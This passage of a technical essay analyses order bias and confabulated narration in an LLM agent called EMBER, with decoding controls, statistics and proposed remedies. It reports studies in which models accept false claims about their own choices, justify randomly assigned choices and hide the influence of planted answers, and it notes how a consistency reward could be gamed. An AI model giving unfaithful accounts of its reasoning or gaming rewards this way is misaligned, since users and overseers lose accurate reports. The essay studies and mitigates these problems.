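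The objection also doesn't apply to most of the changes in *Tampered ML*. The team estimates, based on reviews by people with graduate training in machine learning, that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Pairs without a clearly better option can therefore account for at most 14 of Opus 4.6's 46 percentage points.

### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Johansson and colleagues' card trick, in which people defended a choice they hadn't made, has a counterpart for language models. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu had 15 models each judge 200 pairs of responses, choosing the better one and explaining why. Wu then replied as if the model had made the opposite choice, with a line such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked for more detail.

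Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1–33.0% of the time. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 had called Response A unhelpful and repetitive, but after the false attribution it praised A as focused and clear.

This test is easier than the card trick because the model's original answer is still in the prompt. When Wu had the models give only a letter at first, without reasons, DeepSeek R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. R1 seems to have relied on its written reasons to identify which option it had chosen. R1 was an extreme case. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still rejected nearly every false attribution.

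Models were also more likely to accept a false attribution when their original preference was weak. Order effects should be largest in the same cases, so a model may be most willing to defend either option when the order of the list can decide which one it picks.

### How an accident could become a preference

Suppose an agent picks `journal` mainly because it comes first on the menu, then writes that it prefers private reflection to interrupting people. The software saves this sentence and includes it in later prompts. The stated preference can then lead the agent to choose `journal` wherever it appears on the menu, so shuffling the menu from then on wouldn't remove the effect. A later explanation that cited the preference might be accurate about the later choice, although the preference began as an accident of menu order.

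This is an inference, because none of these experiments followed an order effect through an agent's memory, but there is evidence for some of the steps. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. When Shkolnikov instead picked an option by sampling and added it to the conversation, the models' later answers favoured that option about 99% of the time, and their explanations justified it. This shows that models can produce reasons afterwards for a choice that was made at random. It doesn't show that they would choose the same option again, because the question was about what they had already chosen.

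Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked a model to choose again. Gemma 3 12B picked one of two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new facts about the city, but made it more likely to keep that answer.

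An answer already in the conversation can also influence a model without appearing in its explanation. Chua and Evans planted an answer as if the model had given it earlier, then asked the model to reconsider. When the planted answer changed the final one, the three reasoning models acknowledged this 0–10% of the time, and the non-reasoning models never did.

This could happen in EMBER, since each prompt includes the agent's five latest journal entries. But the entries Savage quotes are about people and ideas, not why the agent chose to write them, so there is no sign that it did.

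## Measuring both biases in an agent

An agent like EMBER might be reading its neurons, following the order of its menu, or elaborating on the names in its prompt, and its journal could look much the same in each case. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the neural signals, the menu order or the names while holding the other two fixed. This is fairly easy with EMBER because its language model receives only text, which the experimenter can save, edit and send again.

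### One experiment for signal, order and wording

Each time the network triggers a reflection, the software saves the whole prompt, including the firing pattern, the identity description and the recent journal entries. The experimenter later sends the prompt back to the model in 32 versions, one for each combination of four signals, four menu orders and two sets of labels. The model's test responses don't go into the agent's journal, because they could affect later versions.

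| Signal in the prompt | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Real: the pattern logged at that moment | Everything | Nothing |
| Shuffled: the pattern from another occasion | Format, names, realistic combinations of concepts | The link between pattern and moment |
| Matched random: concepts and rates drawn at random from the logs | Format, length, range of rates | The realistic combinations too |
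| None: a statement that no reading is available | The rest of the prompt | The whole pattern |

The experimenter can present the menu in the four balanced orders described earlier. The concepts inside the firing pattern also form a list, so their order needs randomising too. Otherwise a model that favours early items might write about whichever concept comes first.

One set of labels uses meaningful names, such as `self:growth` and `journal`, and the other uses codes, such as `concept_4471` and `K7`. The description of each action is the same in both sets. If the codes change what the agent writes or does, a follow-up can replace the concept names and the action names separately.

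Testing every combination also shows whether one influence depends on another, which separate tests of signal and order would miss. Order should matter most when the model has little other information, so an agent might follow the menu's order when its signal is random but not when it is real.

### Why shuffling is better than switching off

When Savage switched off the network, this removed the trigger, the list of concepts and the variety that the list brought to each prompt all at once. Waking the model at the same moments would restore the trigger. But comparing the real signal with no signal would still show only that having a pattern in the prompt mattered, since an invented list of concepts might have had the same effect. Shuffled patterns are a better comparison because they are as long, varied and plausible as the real ones. If the output follows whichever pattern is in the prompt,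 the pattern's content must have mattered.

To detect the signal's influence, the experimenter needs to check whether the messages move with the readings when the signals are shuffled, because comparing only the total number of messages can miss it. Suppose the model messages Liam whenever his population fires at more than 30 times baseline. Shuffling moves the high readings to other occasions without changing how many there are, so the total stays about the same even though the messages are sent at different times.

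Shuffling also separates the signal from the agent's memory. The same conversation shapes both the firing and the journal, so an entry about Liam could match that day's firing even if the model ignored the pattern. With a shuffled signal, the signal and the memory point to different subjects. If the entry matches the pattern in the prompt, the model must have used that pattern. The model probably relied on memory if the entry instead matches the pattern the experimenter removed.

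*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) compared all four kinds of signal in a system that reconstructs sentences from brain recordings. A volunteer had listened to speech while sensors recorded the brain's magnetic fields. A decoder used five recordings of each word to score possible words, and a language model helped turn the candidates into a plausible sentence. The test used 100 short requests that a patient might make.

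| Signal | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 36.6% |
| None (language model only) | 73.8% |
| Shuffled between words | 88.3% |
| Matched noise | 97.1% |

The false signals caused more errors than no signal, presumably because the system treated them as evidence and moved away from sentences that the language model would have chosen by itself. How useful the recordings appear therefore depends on the control. They reduce errors by about 61 percentage points compared with false signals, but by only 37 compared with no signal.

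### Lessons from decoding brain recordings

Researchers who turn brain recordings into text learned from experience that these controls matter. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Hyejeong Jo and others trained one version of a well-known type of decoder on EEG from people reading and another on random numbers, then tested each version on both. The version trained on random numbers shows what score a model can reach just by learning what sentences in the dataset usually look like.

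With the language model BART, all four combinations scored between 13.7% and 14.2% on BLEU-1, which measures how many of the output's words appear in the correct sentence. Training and testing on real EEG gave the lowest score. Supplying the correct previous words at each step raised the scores to 39.3–39.7%, with almost no difference between EEG and noise. Given EEG from someone reading a film review, the decoder wrote about a man's election to the US House of Representatives in 1946. After training on EEG, another language model, T5, scored slightly higher on EEG (16.6%) than on noise (15.4%).

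Later teams responded by changing the data, the score or the decoder. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* repeated the comparison with eight models and found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise. The researchers blamed the dataset, which has no repeated readings of the same sentence by the same person on different days. They recorded people silently recalling the same sentences many times. The correlation between numerical representations of the signal and the text was 0.09–0.17 with EEG and 0.01–0.07 with noise.

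Despite the apparent improvement, the noise scores for all eight models are identical to those on the old dataset, to two decimal places of a percentage. This suggests that the team reused the old scores instead of running the control on the new data. Because the same sentences also appear in training and testing, the result doesn't show that a model can generate new sentences from EEG, as the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes.

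Checking whether a decoder's output matches the right text better than other texts can reveal that the decoder ignores its input. Wang and colleagues compared three decoders using BLEU-1 with one reference sentence per recording. A decoder that wrote the same sentence every time scored highest, at 11.9%, ahead of their own decoder, SemKey (9.0%), and GLIM (7.8%). They also compared the meaning of each output with the right text and 23 others. SemKey's output matched the right text 16.2% of the time and GLIM's 10.7%, while the repetitive decoder did no better than chance.

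A model can also score well on noise if the experimenter accidentally leaves a clue in the input. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) describes a test in which a model given random noise ranked the correct next token first 66.3% of the time, because the length of the input identified the sentence. With inputs of equal length, the model scored 1.5% on noise and 5.1% on real recordings.

Jayalath and Parker Jones found a similar clue in an influential decoder that processes all the words in a sentence together. Its data windows overlapped, and the overlap revealed how long each word lasted. The decoder identified 22.3% of words from real recordings and 22.0% from synthetic signals with the same overlap. When they processed each word separately, accuracy on real recordings fell to 9.5%. But on the patient requests, where the windows did not overlap, the error rate was 36.6% for the simpler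 decoder and 79.4% for the original, each combined with the same language model. In EMBER, the number of active concepts could be a similar clue, so the random signal should list as many concepts as the real one it replaces.

A control without any brain signal is still hard to beat. *EEGHyena2* (2026) gave a language model the same opening words and length limit as an EEG decoder. After the opening, the language model recovered slightly more of the correct content words than the decoder, though every method recovered fewer than 3%. The decoder did better on a measure that rewards correct word order.

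A model might do badly on noise just because the input is unfamiliar, so failing on noise doesn't prove that it reads its signal properly. This could partly explain why SemKey wrote gibberish when given noise. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a more convincing pair of tests on a decoder for brain scans. When random scores replaced the evidence from the scans, the decoder performed no better than chance. When the experimenters erased the text it had produced so far, it got worse for a while and then recovered, so the scans were still guiding it. An experimenter could erase EMBER's journal and see whether its new entries still followed the firing.

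Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) did the research most like EMBER. In *Can neurons speak?*, they used public recordings of neurons in mice watching films to train a system that describes the scene from the firing. For a scene left out of training, the descriptions had an average similarity of 0.37 to captions of the right frames, compared with 0.02 for random words. That gap exaggerates the neurons' contribution, because the team put the score of a random caption at about 0.28. In a stricter test with new photographs, descriptions scored 0.282 against the right caption and 0.222 against the wrong one. The firing did contribute something, but most of the similarity was what any two image descriptions would share.

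Descriptions based on visual areas needed about 30 to 100 neurons to beat a random caption. Descriptions based on the hippocampus, which the team included as a non-visual control, never beat one. The system produced a description in every case, so the presence of a description was not evidence that there were enough neurons to support it.

### Four measures and their blind spots

The simplest measure of position bias is the share of choices that go to the first slot:

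F = n₁/N

Here n₁ is the number of first-slot choices and N is the total number of choices. If the orders are balanced, a model with no position bias should have an F of about 1/k for k actions, or 25% for EMBER's four. If `journal` is always first, F can't distinguish a preference for the first slot from a preference for journaling. F also misses preferences that cancel out, as they did in Seo's larger image-choosing model.

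A second measure compares the action probabilities under two orders, o and o′:

D(o, o′) = ½ Σₐ |P(a | o) − P(a | o′)|

D is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the two orders never lead to the same action. If moving `journal` from first to last reduces its share from 80% to 60%, and no other action loses share, D is 0.2. The formula can also compare two signals instead of two orders, so it measures the influence of the menu and the neurons on the same scale.

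Opposite effects on different occasions can still cancel out in D, unless the experimenter samples each saved prompt several times and calculates D separately for each prompt. Small samples, however, make D positive even when order has no effect. With four equally likely actions and 60 decisions per order, chance alone gives an average D of about 0.13. To account for chance, the experimenter can randomly shuffle the order labels among the decisions many times, recalculating D each time, and check how often it is at least as large as the real value.

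Neither measure says anything about the text. For that, a judge can read a narration and pick which of m firing patterns was in the prompt. Chance is 1/m. If each pattern is equally likely and the judge has an error rate of e, the text carries at least this many bits about the pattern:

I ≥ log₂ m − H(e) − e log₂(m − 1)

H(e) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability e. If a judge picks the right pattern from four candidates 60% of the time, the text contains at least 0.4 of the 2 bits needed to identify the pattern every time.

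A narration can pass this test if one name is copied and everything else is invented, much as an NLA's description can identify an activation even though most of its claims are false. Some of the wrong candidates should therefore contain the same names with different rates, but none should be identical to the right one. In Wang and colleagues' test with 24 candidates, even the correct sentences scored only 89.9%, perhaps because some of the alternatives were duplicates.

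If the judge does no better than chance, the problem may be the judge rather than the narrator. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) compares random, decoded and correct keywords, and the results with correct keywords show how well the rest of the system works when its input is right. For EMBER, the experimenter could write a few accurate narrations by hand and check that the judge can match them.

The fourth measure is the share of claims that the signal supports:

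C = supported claims / all claims

"Liam's population is firing far above baseline" might count as supported, while "because I miss our conversations" would not. The experimenter should score each narration against both its own pattern and a shuffled one, because a vague sentence, or one about EMBER's only user, could fit nearly every pattern. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the narration depends on its pattern. C also ignores omissions, so a narration consisting of one accurate sentence scores 100% even if it leaves out the most active concept.

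When a language model judges the claims, its mistakes change C. If it accepts a share s of the supported claims and a share f of the unsupported ones, the observed share O can be corrected:

C = (O − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims (s) and 20% of unsupported ones (f). An observed score of 70% corresponds to a true score of 67%, and a narrator that invented everything would still score 20%. People need to check a sample of claims from each condition to estimate s and f, because a judge may be more lenient with text about `self:growth` than with text about `concept_4471`. A judge can also have a position bias, so the candidates in the matching test need shuffling too.

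*NeuroNarrator* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes clinical descriptions of EEG. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference descriptions from measurements and labels, and also scored the system's output against them. Human experts scored 1,500 descriptions, and their scores had a similar distribution. This leaves open whether GPT-4.1 and the experts agreed on individual descriptions, because two judges can give the same number of fives to different descriptions.

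The team removed parts of the system to see which ones helped, but didn't report testing it with noise or another patient's EEG. On a dataset of EEG events, the labels in the system's text had a balanced accuracy of 19.2%, compared with 23–42% for models built to classify EEG. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the team tuned those models to each dataset, but it shows how a description can resemble its reference and still get the event wrong.

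### What EMBER's 23 actions can show

One `reach_out` in 23 actions is a rate of 4.3%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 22%. The agent could therefore be contacting its user as often as once in every five actions, or almost never. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 23, a second run of 23 actions would contain no `reach_out` 36% of the time. A single event also can't support Savage's suggestion that `reach_out` needs a stronger or more specific pattern than `journal`.

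Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes 23 independent decisions. The message and the first journal entry came from the same cluster of impulses, minutes apart, and other entries may also have shared a cluster. If clusters contain c actions on average, with a correlation of ρ between actions in the same cluster, n actions are worth roughly

n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With three actions per cluster and a correlation of 0.5, both invented for illustration, 23 actions are worth about 12. One message in 12 gives an interval of 0.2% to 38%. The missing count of `silent` choices adds a further problem. If the model also chose silence 77 times, the rate of messages per decision was 1%, not 4.3%.

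To find out whether the menu's order matters, suppose the true rate of `reach_out` is 4% when it comes second and 20% when it comes first. The number of decisions needed for each order is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 4% and 20%, n is 61, and a more cautious version of the formula gives about 75. Four orders would need up to 300 independent decisions. At EMBER's pace of 23 actions in three days, that would take 39 days, or longer if actions come in clusters.

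Resending saved prompts is much faster, but many answers to one prompt can't replace answers from many occasions. Sending the prompt behind the first message 200 times would be useful for showing how often that prompt leads to `reach_out`, but it wouldn't show how the agent behaves at other times. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) handles a similar problem by averaging each person's scores before comparing real with scrambled EEG, so that each person counts once. For EMBER, each cluster of impulses should likewise count once.

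The 22 journal entries would allow a small matching test once Savage releases the logs. With four candidate patterns per entry, a judge would get 5.5 right on average by guessing, and would need at least 10 to beat chance at the 5% level. A pass would not show whether the entries followed the firing or the conversations that shaped it, because these logs contain no shuffled signals. Entries from the same cluster would again make the result look more certain than it is.

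### A threshold that noise can cross

The timing of the agent's reflections should also be compared with what noise alone would produce. The agent reflects when activity rises above triple its baseline at least three times in five minutes. How often noise would cause this depends on how many neurons represent a concept and how long the software counts their spikes, but Savage gives neither number.

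Suppose a concept has one neuron, which fires randomly 0.9 times per second on average, and the software counts spikes over one second. Three times baseline is 2.7 spikes, so three spikes are enough. If the spikes are independent, the probability of at least three is

1 − e^(−0.9) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9²/2) ≈ 0.063

The neuron would therefore cross the threshold in about 6% of windows. Pooling many neurons averages out the noise, but a shorter window brings some of it back.

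| Neurons per concept | Window | Chance of crossing per window | Expected crossings in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 6.3% | 19 |
| 2 | 1 second | 1.0% | 3 |
| 50 | 1 second | practically zero | practically zero |
| 50 | 0.1 seconds | 0.025% | 0.75 |

With 50 neurons and a 0.1-second window, noise would produce three or more crossings in about 4% of five-minute periods. If the software checks every window, that is roughly four false reflections per concept in eight idle hours.

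Savage concludes from the 24 impulses in the 15 minutes after the first conversation that learned connections were spreading activity. A single neuron with a one-second window would produce about 57 in that time without any learning. With 50 neurons and the same window, even one impulse would be strong evidence against independent noise.

The readings before the first message were much higher than three times baseline, but even a high multiple can be noise. With one neuron and a 50-millisecond window, a single spike is 22 times baseline. The logged values suggest that these readings came from many spikes. If the software counts spikes against a fixed baseline, each extra spike raises the reading by the same amount. Two of the readings for Liam, 19.4 and 20.2, differ by only 0.8, so one spike adds at most about 0.9, allowing for rounding. A reading of 19.4 then represents at least 21 spikes,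 which independent noise averaging about one spike would practically never produce.

Neurons in a connected network are not independent, however, and a chance burst could spread through connections unrelated to what the agent learned about Liam. A suitable null model would be the same network with its learned weights shuffled among the connections, run on the same noise for the same number of hours. If the shuffled network triggered reflections about as often as the real one, what the agent had learned would not explain when it acted.

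## Reducing both biases

Researchers have tested remedies for order effects on thousands of multiple-choice questions, while most remedies for confabulated narration are still proposals. Neither kind of remedy solves the other problem. For example, an agent that chooses the same action in every menu order can still make up its reason for choosing it.

### Shuffling and averaging

Suppose the software sends one saved EMBER prompt to the model 240 times in each of the four balanced orders described earlier. The invented counts below show how often the model picks each action.

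| Action | `journal` first | `reach_out` first | `continue` first | `silent` first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `journal` | 180 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 47.4% |
| `reach_out` | 36 | 135 | 60 | 60 | 30.3% |
| `continue` | 12 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 11.1% |
| `silent` | 12 | 15 | 20 | 60 | 11.1% |

The model messages the user 15% of the time when `journal` comes first in the menu and 56% when `reach_out` does. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the menu before every decision. This adds no overhead, and over many decisions no action gains from its place in the list. But single decisions stay arbitrary, because whether the user gets a message still depends heavily on the shuffle.

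Averaging uses several orders for the same decision. With K orders, the average probability of action a is

P̄(a) = (1/K) Σₒ P(a | o)

If the agent picks an action at random using these averages as probabilities, it behaves as if it had shuffled once and asked once, so the extra runs don't help. They help only if the agent takes the action with the highest average. Order then stops mattering, but the agent will always journal when it gets this prompt, even though the model picked `reach_out` in almost a third of the runs.

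Four actions have 24 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list takes only as many runs as there are actions, and *BiasBusters* did this with its lists of five interchangeable tools. Rotation puts each action in every slot equally often, but it doesn't balance which actions come before which others. The balanced orders take as many runs as rotation and put each action ahead of every other exactly half the time.

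Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained models to answer consistently across the four rotations of the answer options and the reverse order. Training on all 24 orders instead of these five raised the share of questions with a correct majority answer from 75% to 77% on one test, but took nearly five times as much computation.

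Extra runs can take much less computation if the prompts share most of their text. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, store the model's computations for the shared part and reuse them for every order. For this to work in EMBER, the menu would have to come last. If a prompt had 3,000 tokens of identity, memory and readings, followed by a 100-token menu, four orders would require processing 3,400 tokens instead of 12,400.

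Guda and colleagues found that averaging over orders raised accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, though one model lost almost 10 points on science questions. A choice between journaling and messaging has no right answer, so averaging can make it more consistent but not more accurate.

Another option is for the agent to act only when the orders agree. In Seo's image experiment, this rule kept a small model's better choices but discarded many of a larger model's good ones. Sampling makes the rule stricter. With one draw from each order in the example, all four would agree only 5% of the time. The agent needs a fallback for the other 95%, and if that fallback is `silent`, the rule strongly favors silence.

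### Estimating the bias and dividing it out

PriDe, a method that Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, repeats only a small share of the questions, such as 5%, to estimate the bias. It then corrects the answers to the rest, which need one run each. With four rotations for each repeated question, the average is 1.15 runs per question.

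To estimate the bias of slot k, PriDe multiplies the probabilities of whatever stood in that slot across the K orders and takes the K-th root:

bₖ ∝ [∏ₒ P(slot k | o)]^(1/K)

Each action appears in each slot once, so the model's preferences among the actions affect all slots equally and cancel out. In the example, the first slot received 75%, 56.25%, 25% and 25% of the choices, which have a geometric mean of 0.403. The geometric mean for each of the other slots is 0.134. Rescaling these values to add up to 100% gives a bias of 50% for the first slot and 16.7% for each of the others.

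The correction divides each action's share by the bias of its slot and rescales the results:

| Action, in the first order | Raw share | Slot bias | Share ÷ bias | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `journal` | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| `reach_out` | 15% | 16.7% | 0.9 | 30% |
| `silent` | 5% | 16.7% | 0.3 | 10% |
| `continue` | 5% | 16.7% | 0.3 | 10% |

The other three orders give the same corrected shares because the invented counts satisfy PriDe's main assumption, that a slot multiplies the weight of whatever is in it by a fixed factor.

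Real biases are less regular. In Guda and colleagues' tests, PriDe reduced how much accuracy depended on the letter of the right answer by 24% on average, but the variance of each option's probability across orders nearly tripled. Results were better with newer models in tests by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, where PriDe increased agreement between orders in 19 of 21 comparisons. In one of the exceptions, Llama 3.1 8B compared pairs of answers from the JudgeBench set and gave the same verdict in both orders 34.8% of the time without PriDe, but only 16.2% with it. A single average correction can do harm on prompts where the bias is in the opposite direction.

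Jeong and colleagues estimate the bias from prompts with no content, so they need no real questions. But a model might treat an empty menu differently from one that lists real actions.

PriDe also needs probabilities, which not every developer provides. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers per prompt. Once the bias is known, an agent could correct single answers with fewer calls by rejecting some of them. In the example, the software would accept a third of first-slot answers and all answers from other slots, and ask again after each rejection. The accepted answers would follow the corrected shares, and each decision would take an average of two calls when `journal` comes first.

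### Telling the model to ignore the order

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options "have been randomly shuffled" and that it should consider them without bias. They measured the bias by grouping questions by the letter of the right answer and taking the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. The bias rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points on one test and from 3.3 to 3.9 on another. This also counts against the idea that the model was making a sensible inference from the order, because it had been told the order was random.

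Szeider's instruction to treat soothing words as cosmetic also failed in two of the four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and newer models may follow such an instruction better, but developers who rely on one should still test whether it works.

Removing the option letters reduced the bias far more in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the model had to write out its chosen option, the bias fell to 1.0 and 0.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. EMBER's model already answers with the name of an action, so this change would help it little.

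Reasoning before answering barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on MT-Bench, another set of paired answers, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement between the two orders from 25.2% to 68.2%.

### Models that disregard order

Training can make a model more consistent. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues had models answer each question in several orders. An answer gained a point for being right and lost one for being wrong. It gained or lost another point depending on whether it agreed with the answers in other orders. With reasoning, Llama's agreement on MT-Bench rose from 68.2% to 88.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats each order as a separate question, raised it to 80.6%, so much of the gain probably came from practice at the task.

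Some position bias remained after the training. On JudgeBench, the trained Llama gave the same verdict 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed, but 45.5% of the time when only the order changed.

This reward would be risky for an agent like EMBER. Nobody can say whether journaling was the correct action, so the reward couldn't include points for accuracy, and a model could earn a perfect score by always journaling. Guda and colleagues noticed a similar loophole in their light fine-tuning, which rewards a model for giving an option the same probability in every order. A model could do this by rating all options equally, so they added a penalty for indecision. The fine-tuning reduced variance across orders by 59% on average.

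Other methods change the model's calculation so that the order of the options cannot affect it. PINE, introduced in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), does this without training. It lets each option draw on all the others, not just the earlier ones. In every layer, it ranks the options by their relevance to the text that the model is processing, then assigns positions by rank instead of original order.

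PINE took about twice the normal running time with two options and eight times with 20 documents. On a set of reasoning problems, it raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 78.9% in shuffled order to 87.6%. That gain is probably overstated, because the unmodified model scored 87.8% with the better answer always first and 80.3% with it always second, which should average to about 84% in shuffled order.

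*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) numbers the words of every option from the same starting position and prevents the options from drawing on one another, so that their order cannot affect the answer. Models need fine-tuning to work this way. An ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B answered 56.3% of science questions correctly on average across all orders, but it got only 26.9% right in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 65.0% regardless of order, compared with about 60% for a vote among the ordinary model's answers over all orders. In practice, the guarantee held only at high numerical precision, because reordering a sum can change its rounding errors.

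Both methods need access to the model's weights, which rules out Sonnet 4.6. Savage designed EMBER to work with other language models, so an open model could replace it. But even a model unaffected by order could be biased toward the word `journal` or influenced by the condition attached to `reach_out`.

A developer may sometimes want the order to matter, for example when listing actions from least to most intrusive so that the agent uses the first one that suffices. Shuffling the list would remove that instruction. It is safer to state the priority in words and still shuffle the list, because a written rule applies when the order changes.

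### Keeping noise away from the narrator

The surest way to keep the language model from narrating noise is to filter the noise out before it reaches the model. EMBER's trigger could compare each concept's firing with firing in the shuffled-weight network described earlier, instead of with a fixed multiple of baseline.

The threshold has to account for the number of comparisons. EMBER's knowledge graph had 64 nodes by the end of the script. If the software checked 64 concepts every five minutes for eight hours, it would make 6,144 comparisons a night. A threshold that noise crosses 5% of the time would let through about 307 false signals a night. Limiting them to one every ten nights would require a threshold that noise crosses only once in about 61,000 comparisons.

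A threshold this strict would miss weak but real signals. If readings follow a bell curve and a learned association raises them by three standard deviations, the 5% threshold would catch 91% of these signals, while the strict one would catch about 12%. Whisper has the same trade-off between ignoring noise and keeping real speech.

Signals that pass should reach the model as measurements with a margin of error, labeled with neutral codes instead of suggestive names. The margin matters because small differences between readings can be noise. By the earlier estimate, a reading of 19.4 for Liam came from at least 21 spikes. If the spikes were independent, their count would typically vary by about its square root, so the reading could be off by as much as 4. The readings of 19.4, 20.2 and 23.3 may therefore reflect the same level of activity.

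The margin should come from the measurements, because the confidence statements that activation oracles produced about their own answers were useless. The software can restore the names after the model identifies the readings that stand out. This step and the stricter trigger are still proposals for agents like EMBER.

Better evidence supports making "no interpretation" a normal answer. In Aggarwal's experiment, models answered far fewer unknowable questions when they first had to decide whether each one was knowable. But the experiment doesn't show how many good readings a cautious narrator would throw away. An agent's prompt could list "no interpretation" alongside the other possible replies, and the software should accept it without asking again.

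### Tying claims to readings

If the narrator does interpret a signal, the prompt can require it to cite a reading for every claim. For "Liam's population was firing far above baseline", it could cite reading `r1`, and ordinary software could check that `r1` exists and is high enough to support the claim. The narrator would have no reading to cite for "because I miss our conversations", so the software would delete that claim or mark it as speculation.

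A citation doesn't guarantee that a claim was based on the cited reading, because a model can write the claim first and attach a plausible reading afterwards. To detect this, an experimenter can replace the cited reading, `r1`, with a different one and see whether the claim changes.

A second model can then check whether each reading supports its claim. It should see the claim and the readings, but not the agent's journal or character description. It should also be a different model from the narrator, because *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists self-preference and position bias among the weaknesses of AI feedback.

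Suppose the checker accepts 95% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, as in the earlier example. If half of the narrator's claims are supported, 83% of the claims that pass will be supported. If only a tenth are, the figure drops to 35%, so a checker isn't enough when the narrator invents nearly everything. Training a better narrator is another option, but even Flow-NLA's improved descriptions of activations consisted mostly of unsupported claims. Researchers often use models to score claims, but citing and filtering claims about neural firing remain untested.

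### Separating measurements from interpretations in memory

EMBER already has a store for exact facts, which Savage calls "perfect recall", and a separate journal. The firing readings could go into the fact store, along with the time of each reading and the range that noise produces. Interpretations would go into the journal with a label. The software would also stop adding the five latest journal entries to every prompt.

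This is also only a proposal, but it has some indirect support. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a model changed its answer more readily when it couldn't see its earlier one. An agent that can't see its old interpretations should likewise reach new ones more easily. But it would also seem less like a continuous character, and continuity is presumably one reason for having the journal. As a compromise, the agent could look up old entries when a user asks about them.

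### Choosing the action before writing the text

Splitting the choice and the narration into two calls makes both easier to study. If the first call returns only an action, an experimenter can repeat it with many prompt orders using little compute, and the narration can't have influenced the action because it comes later.

Even with the split, the narration can be false. In Shkolnikov's experiment, models justified choices that were made for them at random, and a narrator that knows the agent picked `reach_out` could justify that choice in the same way. Hiding the choice from the narrator prevents this, but the narrator can still misread the signal.

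Choosing first may also strengthen the order effect if it leaves the model no room to reason, given how much Llama benefited from reasoning. A designer could let the model reason before it chooses, as long as the software doesn't save that reasoning as a report of what the neurons did.

### A new reflection step for EMBER

The four readings that preceded EMBER's first message can show how these remedies would work together.

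1. **Filter the signal.** The experimenter runs the network with shuffled weights for 100 simulated nights and records the highest reading from each. Suppose it exceeds 9 times baseline on only five nights. The lowest of the four readings was 19.4, so the software goes ahead. Otherwise it would log them without calling the model.

2. **Choose an action.** The model receives the readings under codes, with their margins of error, and a log of recent conversations. The menu attaches the same condition to every action, that the readings or the log give a reason for it. The software sends the prompt in the four balanced orders and messages the user only if at least three of the four answers are `reach_out`. Otherwise it takes the most common other answer, or `silent` if there is a tie.

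3. **Write the text.** A second call receives the readings with their names restored, and the conversation log, but not the chosen action. The model returns a list of claims, each with its source, or "no interpretation". A different model checks the claims, and the software puts the approved ones into the message or journal entry.

4. **Store the results.** The readings, the four answers and their menu orders go into the fact store. The text goes into the journal, marked as an interpretation, and stays out of later prompts.

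5. **Test the narrator.** In one reflection out of ten, the software also sends the narrator a shuffled pattern and discards the result after scoring it. If the text fits the real pattern as well as the shuffled one that the model received, the narrator is not reading its signal.

With the example's probabilities, the rule in the second step would send a message 7% of the time, compared with the model's corrected preference of 30%. Savage might consider that too cautious, but the low rate would come from a written rule that is easy to change rather than from a side effect of the menu.

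In its actual message, EMBER said it had been thinking more about associative memory. The new version might read, "The neurons assigned to you were firing at about 20 times their baseline. We discussed associative memory this morning. I can't tell whether the two are connected." This is less charming, but Liam could check the first two sentences against the logs.

Each reflection would take six calls instead of one: four to choose, one to write and one to check. EMBER took about eight actions a day, so if `silent` was rare, the total would rise from about eight calls a day to about 48, plus a few for the tests.
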